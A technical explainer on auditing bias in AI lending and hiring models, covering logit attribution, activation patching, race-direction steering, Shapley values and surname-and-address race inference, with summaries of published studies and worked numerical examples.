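Shares of 0.7 and −0.6 can matter even when the gap is only 0.1, because further training can remove one of them. For a weaker application, the credit component might contribute only 0.4. The margins are then 0.5 for Emily and 0.4 for Lakisha, so the model approves both and the lender's audit finds almost no gap. If the lender then trains the model further on its own files and the later component stops contributing, the margins become 0.6 and −0.1, and only Emily gets the loan.

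Shares that cancel may also be harmless, as when a later head removes an earlier head's output. Activation patching helps distinguish these cases. The next table gives Lakisha's margin after the auditor copies outputs from Emily's run into hers, under two assumptions about how the later component works.

| Output copied from Emily's run | If the later component reacts to the name component | If the later component reacts to the name itself |
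|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Name component | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Later component | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Both | 2.1 | 2.1 |

If the later component reacts to the name component, copying the name component's output changes the margin by 0.1, although the name component's direct share is 0.7. The two components then work as a unit that adds 0.1 to the gap. If the later component reacts to the name itself, the copy changes the margin by 0.7. In that case, the model has two separate responses to the name that happen to largely cancel for this applicant but may not for another.

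Tripathy and Buckmann found matched decisions that could conceal such shares. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of mortgage applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of the same applications with Black-associated names. The decision differed in only 22 of 1,500 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. Yet the average difference between the two groups' internal vectors grew through the layers, reaching a length of about 1,200 just before the last layer, which was only about 1% of the size of the vectors themselves. That length does not determine any component's share, because much of the difference may be at right angles to the direction that separates approval from denial.

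### Fair-lending questions in GPT-2

An early study of model components in a lending task came from the card company Discover Financial Services. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024) gave GPT-2 Small customer complaints and asked it whether they described violations of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, rather than having it decide loans. In one complaint, a woman said that the lender had refused her a higher credit line because she was a single mother.

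The margin of "Yes" over "No" averaged 0.81 on eight such prompts, or odds of about 2.26 to 1. "Yes" was the right answer to all eight, so a model that leaned toward "Yes" on any question would have done as well. The two words together had at most about 5% of the probability, so GPT-2 was mostly predicting something other than an answer.

Golgoon and colleagues used direct logit attribution on these prompts, then activation patching on a different set. In the second set, a man with a credit score of 600 qualifies for \$80,000, while a woman with the same income and a score of 800 qualifies for \$40,000. The model has to judge whether this is a gender-based violation. In the corrupted version, the second applicant is also a man. The experiment therefore contrasts both the outputs ("Yes" against "No") and the inputs (a woman against a man).

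The table lists the heads with the largest effects. Head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero.

| Test | Heads that favour "Yes" | Heads that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution, eight complaints | 11.4, 8.9, 6.3 | 0.6, 11.0, 10.7 |
| Patching, late layers, four pairs | 10.2, 10.7, 11.3 | 9.6, 10.6 |
| Patching, early layers, four pairs | 0.4, 1.7, 2.1 | 0.10, 5.0 |

Head 10.7 opposes "Yes" in one test and favours it in the other. The tests use different prompts and measure different quantities, since direct attribution covers one run and patching compares two. A head that contributed −0.3 when the second applicant was a woman and −0.5 when the applicant was a man would oppose "Yes" in both runs and still have a positive share of the gap. An auditor who relied on the head's sign in one kind of test could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

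Patching also showed where the gender cue entered, with effects concentrated at the second applicant's name, the words "She" and "gender", and the last token. Information about the name began to reach the last position around layers 5 and 6. MLP layers also mattered, especially the first and last.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because the gap being attributed to the heads was tiny. The reported margin averaged about 0.09 with a woman as the second applicant and −0.12 with a man. Patching scores are fractions of this gap, so a head that moved the margin by 0.1 would appear to close about half of it. Running the model at a different numerical precision could change a margin by more than the whole gap. Golgoon and colleagues name prompts with larger margins as a goal for later research. Their task also differs from a lending decision because the right answer depends on the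 applicant's gender, so a head that responds to gender is doing what the task requires.

### Race in mortgage approvals and interest rates

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) told five open models, with between 7 and 104 billion parameters, to act as loan officers for 197 simulated mortgage applications. Each application appeared once with the applicant's race given as White and once as Black. When the applications included a full financial profile, every model quoted Black applicants a higher interest rate on average, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The paper cites a gap of 6.5 basis points in actual US mortgages after controlling for similar financial details.

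The direction of the gap could depend on whether the model was asked about interest rates or approval. When the prompt contained only a credit score and a race, Mistral 7B generally offered Black applicants with scores below 600 higher interest rates than White ones, but it was also more confident about approving them. An auditor who tested only approvals would have concluded that the model favoured Black applicants.

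To find where race acted inside Mistral, Cook and Kazinnik used pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white". They recorded every layer's output for both sentences in a pair and subtracted one from the other. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce the differences to one race vector per layer. In the approval task, the last few layers responded most strongly to race. In the interest-rate task, very early layers also responded strongly, which Cook and Kazinnik interpret as a more basic reaction to race.

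Their maps compare two applicants and show where the model's internal vectors differ by race. They don't compare two answers, so the difference may favour neither "yes" nor "no". An auditor can look for shares of the gap in layers with a strong response, but still has to compute them.

Interest rates need care because a rate covers several tokens and has no obvious distractor. If the model quotes 4.25% to one applicant and 4.75% to the other, and each digit is a token, the auditor can compare "7" with "2" at the first digit where the rates differ. The text before that digit is the same in both runs except for the applicant's race, so the shares still add up to the gap.

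Cook and Kazinnik then tried to close the gaps by adding a multiple of the race vector to the output of every layer. They tested multiples from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept the one that left the smallest average gap. The table gives their results for full applications with the race stated. The gap is the average absolute difference between the rates offered to the two versions of an application.

| Model | Gap before (basis points) | Gap after | Pairs with different rates, before | After |
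|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 64 | 53 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 75 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 24 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 52 | 19 |

Across all experiments, the gap shrank by 33% on average and by 72% at most, so it never disappeared. In one experiment with Mistral, where the prompt signalled race through the applicant's university, the average gap nearly halved, but the number of pairs with different rates rose from 58 to 72, so the differences became smaller but more common.

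Cook and Kazinnik write that the method does not impair overall performance, but they measure only the gap between the groups, not whether the adjusted rates reflect an applicant's risk as well as the original ones did. They also report the reductions on the same simulated applications that they used to choose the multiple, so the effect on new applications could be smaller. For Command R, the best multiple was at the edge of the range they tried, so a larger one might have done better.

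They closed the gap by adjusting the model's activity for only one racial group, which raises a different problem. For four of the five models in the table, the best multiple was negative, which by their key means they adjusted the activity for White applicants. Those models had set higher rates for Black applicants on average, so the gap presumably shrank because White applicants' rates rose. A lender who did this would have to know each applicant's race and treat applicants differently because of it, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on disparate treatment.

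### Newer studies of hiring

Wang and colleagues applied the two-way contrast to hiring. Each prompt contained two résumés, and the model had to answer "1" or "2". For the internal analysis, they first labeled both candidates as White men without a disability. They then changed one label of the first candidate, for example from male to female, and ran the model again. At every layer, they took the difference between the two runs' final-position vectors and projected it onto the unembedding vector of "1" minus that of "2". They averaged the result over 1,770 pairs of résumés from 177 occupations.

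This measures the running total of the shares at each depth instead of one component's share. Leaving aside the normalisation, the change in the total from one layer to the next is what the later layer adds. Wang and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo-3-32B, an open model, and found that they barely differed in the early layers but diverged in deeper ones. By the last layer, instruction tuning had moved the model toward the first candidate by 0.440 when the label changed to Black and by 0.267 when it changed to female. A disability label moved it away by 0.083.

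These signs match the models' choices. Across all 20 instruction-tuned models, the selection rate was 13% higher for women than for otherwise identical men, 8% higher for Black candidates than for White candidates, and 6% lower for disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues also report the average shift over all layers, which was positive for all three groups (0.184 for race, 0.094 for gender and 0.049 for disability). This average is harder to interpret, because later layers can undo what earlier ones add and only the final total reaches the output. For the two other model pairs they checked, they report only that the layer average was again lowest for disability. They did not split the layers into heads and neurons or patch anything, so their results cover only direct effects.

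Their main result is that post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, amplified the advantage of female candidates by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. But post-training also raised the weight of every qualification by between 235% and 352%. A component that scaled up all the margins would raise every weight by the same percentage, so a general gain in responsiveness would produce much of the amplification.

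Dividing each effect by the weight of a year of education removes any such stretch. By this measure, being female was worth 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 after, and being Black was worth 0.9 before and 1.0 after. The penalty for a disability fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. The weight of education rose more than that of any other qualification. Relative to the other qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by up to about half, while the disability penalty shrank relative to every qualification. The larger absolute effects still affect candidates, because a model that responds strongly to everything also responds strongly to gender.

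Other studies suggest that the components behind a gap differ between models and between attributes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examined a direction in the models' internal activity that represents a candidate's expertise. Pushing the activity along this direction changed hiring decisions in every model tested. But only the Gemma models' decisions were sensitive to expertise, while the Llama models' decisions depended on other attributes. An auditor therefore can't apply a list of components found in one model to another.

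*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used patching to change the race or gender of patients in clinical stories that a model wrote. Patching a single layer had less effect on race than on gender, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better for race, which suggests that information about race is more spread out across layers. In a lending model, a racial gap could similarly be split into small shares across many components. A ranking of single components would then miss most of the gap, and the auditor would have to add up shares over groups of layers.

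The sign of a share also matters. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) ranked MLP neurons by how much their activation differed between demographic groups, ignoring the direction of the difference, and set the top-ranked ones to zero. As the number of neurons grew, the overall bias did not fall steadily but changed direction. The formula for a neuron's share explains how this could happen. If $n_E$ and $n_L$ are its activations in the two runs and $w$ is its output vector, then with the scale held fixed:

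$$g = \frac{(n_E - n_L)\,(w \cdot u)}{s}$$

If two neurons have the same difference in activation but their output vectors push toward opposite answers, their shares of the gap have opposite signs. Ranking neurons by size alone therefore mixes those that widen the gap with those that narrow it.

Component-level audits of hiring are still rare in practice. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tools for inspecting and changing a model's internal activity, includes hiring audits among its speculative applications.

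### The order of checks

Computing the shares for 500 pairs of applications takes 1,000 runs. Patching all 5,200 components of a model in both directions would take 5.2 million runs, while patching only the 20 components with the largest shares takes 20,000. An auditor would therefore compute the shares first and use them to decide which components to patch.

1. **Repeat the decision without changing the name.** The auditor sends each application more than once under the same name, rotates the order of applicants and swaps the answer labels. If the margins vary as much as they do between names, there may be no gap to explain. A gap near zero is not a reason to stop, because large shares may cancel.

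2. **Compute the shares and add them up.** If the total doesn't match the gap, the auditor has missed a component or made a mistake with the normalisation. If most of the gap comes from the change of scale, the model may favour neither name. Approved and rejected applicants should then have gaps in opposite directions. The auditor also needs the size of the shares in individual pairs, because a component that helps Emily in half the pairs and Lakisha in the rest has an average share of zero.

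3. **Compare names from the same group.** Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their analysis with pairs of White-associated names and pairs of Black-associated names. The internal differences were much smaller than between the two groups. If a component's shares are as large for Emily and Anne as for Emily and Lakisha, it responds to names in general, and the auditor has no evidence that it responds to race.

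4. **Change the answer words and the distractor.** The auditor replaces "approve" and "deny" with other words for the same decisions and also measures the gap against "refer". A component whose share disappears when the words change was responding to a token. A share that appears only against "refer" points to a gap in who gets a human review.

5. **Patch the components with the largest shares.** The auditor copies their outputs from Emily's run into Lakisha's and the other way round, alone and in groups, and compares the effects with those of randomly chosen components. This check can overturn a direct share, as when the name component's 0.7 shrank to 0.1. It can also reveal an earlier component that has no direct share but supplies information to the ones that do. Patches at the last position work for any pair of names, but patches at the name itself require names with the same number of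 tokens. The auditor should record both logits and their total probability, in case a patch only damaged the model.

6. **Test the explanation on new applications.** The auditor uses names, loan types and job advertisements that played no part in the earlier checks, and includes many applicants near the cutoff. The auditor then patches the suspected components again and counts how many decisions change. If the components close the gap on the original applications but not on the new ones, the explanation applies only to those prompts. If they close the gap in the margins but no decision changes, they explain a difference that affects no applicant at the current cutoff, though it could at another.

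## When input features stand in for race or gender

An auditor can divide the margin among the fields of an application as well as among the components of a model, producing a list such as +0.9 for the repayment record, +0.5 for income and 0 for race. Lenders can produce such a list for any model, including a conventional scoring model with no attention heads. But a 0 for race is weak evidence that race played no part, because a postcode, a college or a name can stand in for it.

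### Contributions of input fields

Logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring, computes the margin of "approve" over "deny" as a weighted sum of the fields:

$$m = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j$$

The contribution of field $j$ is $b_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, where $x_j$ is the field's value, $b_j$ is its weight, and $\bar{x}_j$ is its average value among all applicants. The contributions add up to the applicant's margin minus the average margin. Since the model has only two outcomes, its score is already contrastive.

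A language model receives the same fields as text. An auditor can add up the scores of the tokens in each field. The auditor can also replace one field with another applicant's value, rerun the model and measure the change in the margin.

US lenders leave race and gender out of their scoring models to comply with fair-lending law, but the remaining fields can carry the same information. Segregated housing links postcodes to race, some colleges have mostly Black students, and first names usually indicate gender. Training gives weight to whatever predicted the outcome of past loans. If repayment differed between racial groups for a reason that no field records, such as family wealth, a postcode linked to race gets some of the weight that race would have had.

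The next table shows average contributions in an invented model of this type.

| Field | White applicants | Black applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | +0.9 | +0.8 | 0.1 |
| Income | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| Postcode | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Race (not an input) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The attribution of 0 for race is correct, since the model never reads it. But the two groups' average margins differ by 0.9, and two-thirds of that difference comes from the postcode. The postcode isn't necessarily an unfair input, because it may predict repayment equally well for both groups. To find out, the auditor has to compare predicted risk with actual repayment in each group.

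Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 personal loans from a US online lending platform whose model used neither race nor gender. They had every field the model read, and they point out that an audit adjusting for all of these fields would correctly find that race and gender had no effect on the decisions. Instead, they compared the returns on loans to different groups, which should be about the same if the lender prices each loan according to its risk. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned 8.3% to 8.8% a year, but loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%.

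Risk aversion doesn't explain these gaps. A risk-averse lender may accept lower returns from safer groups, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the lender set higher target returns for them. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a similar model on the same fields. Their model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Women therefore paid too much for their loans, although the model had no gender field. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but they note that this would violate fair-lending law.

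### Two Shapley values for the same applicant

Many scoring models are not weighted sums, so auditors need another way to divide a score among the fields. A common choice is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. The auditor reveals an applicant's fields one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each field its average effect on the expected score. With two fields, the value of field 1 is:

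$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Here $v$ is the expected score when the auditor knows only the fields in the brackets. Shapley values are additive, so subtracting a field's value for the "deny" logit from its value for the "approve" logit gives its value for the margin.

The definition leaves open how to fill in the unknown fields. The interventional (or marginal) version draws them from all applicants, while the conditional (or observational) version draws them only from applicants who share the known values.

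Suppose a model's score is twice the applicant's postcode group, which is 0 or 1 equally often. The auditor also records each applicant's race as 0 or 1, and in these data it always equals the postcode group. The model never reads race. For an applicant with the value 1 in both fields, the expected scores are:

| What the auditor knows | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
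| Postcode group | 2 | 2 |
| Race | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The versions differ only in the row for race. In the interventional version, knowing the race leaves the postcode group equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected score stays at 1. In the conditional version, every applicant with race 1 also has postcode group 1, so the expected score is 2. The formula then gives:

$$\text{interventional: } \phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2-1) = 1, \quad \phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2-2) = 0$$

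$$\text{conditional: } \phi_{\text{postcode}} = \phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2-2) = 0.5$$

Both pairs add up to 1, the applicant's score of 2 minus the average score of 1. The conditional version gives half the credit to race, a field the model never uses. If race matched the postcode group for only 90% of applicants, its conditional value would be 0.4, and at 50%, where the fields are unrelated, it would be 0.

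The interventional value measures how the score would change if one field were altered and the others stayed the same, while the conditional value measures how much learning what the field contains changes the expected score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional value for debugging and finding mechanisms, and the conditional value for measuring how well a feature predicts the score in the observed data.

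Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model doesn't read should ever get credit. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Merrick and Taly consider such credit paradoxical and defend interventional Shapley values, while Adler and colleagues want a method to detect this indirect influence. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example like the one above to argue that conditional values can mislead when features are highly correlated. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), however, notes that sharing credit between correlated features can reveal hidden dependencies. In its example, a medical model reads body mass index but not weight, and conditional values still give weight credit.

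Interventional values have a different weakness, which is that the auditor has to score combinations that never occur, such as race 1 with postcode group 0. Aas, Jullum and Løland object to this for risk management because it can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) adds that some combinations may be physically impossible. In the loan example, these combinations make no difference to a model that reads only the postcode, but they matter for models that read both fields. The next table compares three models that give every real applicant the same score.

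| Score | Interventional value of race | Conditional value of race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × postcode group | 0 | 0.5 |
| postcode group + race | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 × postcode group − race | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If a lender replaced the middle model with the top one, the interventional value of race would fall from 0.5 to 0, but no decisions would change. The conditional value depends only on the scores and the data, so it is the same for both models. An auditor needs the interventional value to check whether a model uses race as an input. The conditional value is more useful for checking whether the scores vary with race, though it doesn't show whether the difference is justified.

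*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between versions of the Shapley value depends on the purpose. Its two real examples are credit risk and biological discovery, and a different version worked better in each. A lender's report that uses Shapley values is therefore incomplete unless it names the version.

Published work shows that developers can manipulate explanations to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute, so auditors also test the model's decisions directly on inputs they choose and compare outcomes across groups.

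### The loan's ID number

Attribution can also single out a field in a language model's prompt that should have no bearing on the decision. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested how ten open language models judged loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The researchers converted the applications from tables into text, in formats ranging from JSON to ordinary sentences, then scored the prompt's tokens for some of the medium-sized models. On the US data, the loan's ID number, such as LP002101, had the strongest influence on most decisions.

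Azime and colleagues call their attribution results inconclusive. They scored tokens by swapping in values from the other applications in the test set, which may raise the ID's score relative to gender's. Each application has its own ID, so a swap always changes it. But most applicants were men, so if the swapped values follow the mix in the data, "Male" often replaces "Male" and the measured effect of gender shrinks.

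They also scored one fixed answer rather than a margin, so the ID may have raised "Y" and "N" equally. To test this, an auditor can change only the ID and measure the margin of "Y" over "N". If the margin moves by more than it does between repeated runs, the model is using the ID in some way, though any unfamiliar string might have this effect. The ID might also carry information. For example, if the lender numbers its loans by branch, the ID would be a proxy for where the applicant lives. Assigning the IDs at random would remove that information.

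The models also judged credit applications poorly. When they were given the applications as JSON without worked examples, none did better than logistic regression, and many approved or rejected almost everyone. Llama-3-8B showed no gap between men and women on either fairness measure in any of the three countries, but neither did two trivial baselines, one that approved everyone and one that approved no one. A gap of 0, like an attribution of 0, can therefore come from a model that barely uses the application.

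### Inferring race from surname and address

An auditor has to know each applicant's race to compare groups or to compute a conditional value for race. US lenders often don't know it because the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bar them from asking, except for mortgages, where a separate law requires them to record it. Lenders and regulators therefore infer race from other data, deliberately using a proxy for the audit rather than for the lending decision.

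The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the racial mix of people with a given surname, $s$, and the share of each racial group that lives in a given area, $g$. The odds that a person is Black rather than White are:

$$\frac{P(\text{Black} \mid s, g)}{P(\text{White} \mid s, g)} = \frac{P(\text{Black} \mid s)}{P(\text{White} \mid s)} \times \frac{P(g \mid \text{Black})}{P(g \mid \text{White})}$$

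Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is six times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant is Black are 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 6, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. If a White person were instead six times as likely as a Black person to live in the area, the probability would be 10%.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

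The CFPB used the method in cases against car lenders, beginning with a 2013 case that led to a \$98 million fine for Ally Bank. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have also considered tests based on inferred race. Lenders' own practice varies widely, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews with people involved in fair lending. The interviews also suggest that government examinations have been the main reason lenders do this work, so the federal retreat from disparate impact could reduce it.

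### How errors in inferred race change the gap

An auditor still has to turn the probabilities into approval rates for each group. Thresholding assigns a person to a group if the probability exceeds a cutoff and drops anyone with no probability above it. Weighting counts each person toward every group in proportion to the probabilities, so the applicant above would count as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one.

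*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses a small example to show how inferring people's group from their address can exaggerate a gap in approval rates. A richer neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only the addresses and uses a cutoff of 50% labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood A and everyone in the poorer one B, so the estimated gap is 100 points.

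The next table adds other lending policies for the same 200 people. Chen and colleagues also proposed the policy that favours B, and the last two are invented.

| Policy | Approved in richer area (A, B) | Approved in poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B in each area | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
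| Favours A in each area | 90%, 70% | 30%, 10% | 44 | 68 | 27 |
| Race only | 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% | 40 | 16 | 6 |

Weighting is exactly right for the lender that looks only at income, because neighbours of different races have the same chance of approval. It goes wrong when they don't, since it spreads the approvals in each neighbourhood evenly over both groups. Chen and colleagues derive the error in the estimated approval rate of group $u$:

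$$\hat\mu(u) - \mu(u) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[A = u],\, Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A = u)}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, $A$ is the person's true group, and $Z$ is the information used to infer it. The covariance is positive when members of $u$ are approved more often than their neighbours, so weighting underestimates their approval rate. A lender that discriminates between neighbours therefore looks fairer than it is. In the last row, weighting shrinks a gap of 40 points to 6.

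More data of the same kind can't fix the estimate. Under the policy that favours A, the auditor sees 84 approvals in the richer neighbourhood and 16 in the poorer one. Group A could have received as few as 54 of these 100 approvals or as many as 86, so the true gap could be anywhere from 8 to 72 points. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that proxies alone usually can't identify a disparity.

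### The size of the error in real data

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew each applicant's race. They inferred race from neighbourhood alone, because the public records have no surnames. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Lower cutoffs reduced the overstatement, but only because opposite errors happened to cancel. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of unlabelled applicants from 6.5% to 63%.

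Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, compared BISG with race inferred from LinkedIn photographs of small-business loan applicants. Black applicants' approval rate was 2.3 percentage points lower than other applicants' when race was inferred from photographs, but only 1.3 points lower with BISG, which understated the gap by 43%. The photographs are also a proxy, but in a separate set of government-backed loans where borrowers had stated their race, they agreed with it much better than BISG did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.52).

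They also explain how a lender could shrink its measured gap without treating Black applicants better. The lender can approve more people whose surname and address suggest they are Black, including some who aren't, while Black applicants with other surnames or addresses gain nothing. They estimate that regulators who switched to actual race would increase lending to Black borrowers but also shift it toward richer areas, where BISG is more likely to miss Black people.

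Inferred race can also make a gap look larger. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, linked car-insurance prices to the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They then inferred race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. This method labelled almost a third of the Black voters (140,072 of 433,825) as White.

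Such errors mix the groups. If $\beta_k$ is the average premium of group $k$ and $n_{k \to j}$ is the number of its members labelled $j$, the average premium of everyone labelled $j$ is:

$$\tilde\beta_j = \frac{\sum_k n_{k \to j}\,\beta_k}{\sum_k n_{k \to j}}$$

By stated race, Black voters' premiums were \$2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Applying the formula to the label counts puts people labelled Black about \$2.08 above White voters and people labelled White about \$0.37 above them. The gap between the labels would be only \$1.71 if the labelling errors had no other connection to prices.

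The measured gap was actually \$3.42, because both the errors and the premiums depend on where people live. Black voters in mostly Black areas are more likely to be labelled correctly, so the inferred group over-represents areas with higher prices. This increased the gap by more than the mixing reduced it. After Xin and colleagues controlled for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still \$2.27 by inferred race and \$1.74 by stated race.

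Each person's premium in this study was a local average for a standard driver, not the price they had paid. Prices could therefore differ by race only through age, gender and postcode, and postcode was also an input to the inference. Real premiums also depend on driving and credit records, so they might produce a different error.

### Corrections and their assumptions

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, estimate the approval rates by regression. They look for one rate per group that best predicts each applicant's outcome from the race probabilities. If $\Phi$ is the table of probabilities, with one row per applicant, and $Y$ the list of outcomes:

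$$\hat\beta = (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Y$$

For the lender that considers only race, the neighbourhoods' approval rates are 68% and 52%. The regression solves $0.7a + 0.3b = 0.68$ and $0.3a + 0.7b = 0.52$, which gives the correct rates of 80% and 40%. But for the lender that considers only income, the neighbourhoods' approval rates are 100% and 0%, and the regression gives rates of 175% for group A and −75% for group B. The method assumes that an address affects approval only through race, which is false for this lender.

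In practice, errors are less obvious than a negative approval rate. Fisher and colleagues, who work at the software company Stratyfy, tested the methods on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles in 2023. Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of White applicants', but thresholding and weighting made this ratio look closer to 100%. The typical error was 10.6 percentage points for weighting with the standard population figures and 2.2 for regression with figures adjusted for applicants' incomes. The records contain no surnames, so the researchers generated them at random based on each applicant's race. This guaranteed that surnames had no effect of their own on approval, which is a condition the regression requires.

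If the address does affect approval, the auditor can infer race from the surname alone, though the estimates are then noisier. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) keeps the address but allows it to affect the outcome directly. It assumes only that surnames have no further effect among people of the same race who live in the same place and match on the other recorded details. That assumption may be reasonable for a scoring model that never reads surnames, but it is harder to defend for a language model that reads the whole application, because the surname could change the margin directly.

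Paired applications avoid the need to infer race, because the auditor chooses the name. But if both copies have the same postcode, any effect of the postcode on the margin cancels out when they are compared. The auditor also has to vary the postcode, and then use real repayment records to judge whether its effect reflects risk.

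## When internal directions stand in for race or gender

A pattern of activity inside a model can stand in for race, much as a postcode can in a loan application. Researchers who study bias often look for a "race direction", the direction in which a layer's vectors differ, on average, between applications from Black and White applicants. They can then measure an application's position along this direction, shift it, or hold it fixed. But the direction may encode more than race, and the model may not use it in its decisions.

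### Making a race direction

The usual method starts with two sets of prompts that differ in a cue to race, such as the applicant's name. A researcher runs the model on both sets, saves the vectors at one layer, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\mu = \bar h_{\text{Black}} - \bar h_{\text{White}}$$

If the prompts come in pairs that share every other detail, income and credit score cancel in the subtraction. But whatever else the names convey does not cancel. A name can suggest a social class, a region or a generation, and some names are much rarer than others in the training text. Suppose a layer has one dimension each for race, wealth and how common a name is, with these invented averages:

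| | Race | Wealth | Name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-associated names | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| White-associated names | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Difference | 1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Race makes up only half of this direction's squared length. Suppose also that the margin of "approve" over "deny" rises by 1 for each unit of wealth and does not depend on the other two dimensions. Adding the direction to an application lowers the margin by 0.6. An auditor would report that race lowers the chance of approval, even though the model responded only to the wealth that the names suggest. A paired audit has the same ambiguity, because swapping the names changes everything they convey.

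Real models don't represent such qualities in separate, labelled dimensions, so the auditor has to vary the cues. The auditor can choose names that are equally common, include Black-associated names that suggest wealth, or state the applicant's race. If the directions from different cues point the same way, race is a more likely explanation for what they share.

### Representing race and using it

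A language model has to represent an applicant's name to address a letter to her, so a difference between the two averages is unsurprising. It doesn't show that the model treats the applicants differently. The table separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents race | Compare internal vectors under two sets of names | The groups differ more than names within a group do |
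| Race could change the decision | Push the activity along the race direction | The margin moves |
| Race does change the decision | Change only the cue to race, or remove the direction at its normal size | Decisions change, or an existing gap closes |

Suppose we measure pushes along the race direction in units of the usual difference between Emily and Lakisha. Pushes of up to 4 units have no effect on later layers, and each further unit lowers the margin by 0.25. Changing Emily's name to Lakisha is a push of 1, so a margin of 1.5 stays at 1.5. A push of 20 lowers the margin to −2.5 and turns the approval into a denial, so the race direction can change this model's decision even though changing the name doesn't.

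### Hiring gaps that appear with employer details

In one case, there is good evidence that the cue does change decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models 111 real résumés for IT jobs and varied the names and pronouns. Every prompt also included one of four wordings of an instruction not to discriminate, and the main results are averages across the four.

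With a short prompt, the gaps between groups in interview rates were close to zero. They rose to as much as 12 percentage points when the prompt included realistic details: the company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from the careers pages of Meta or General Motors. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no".

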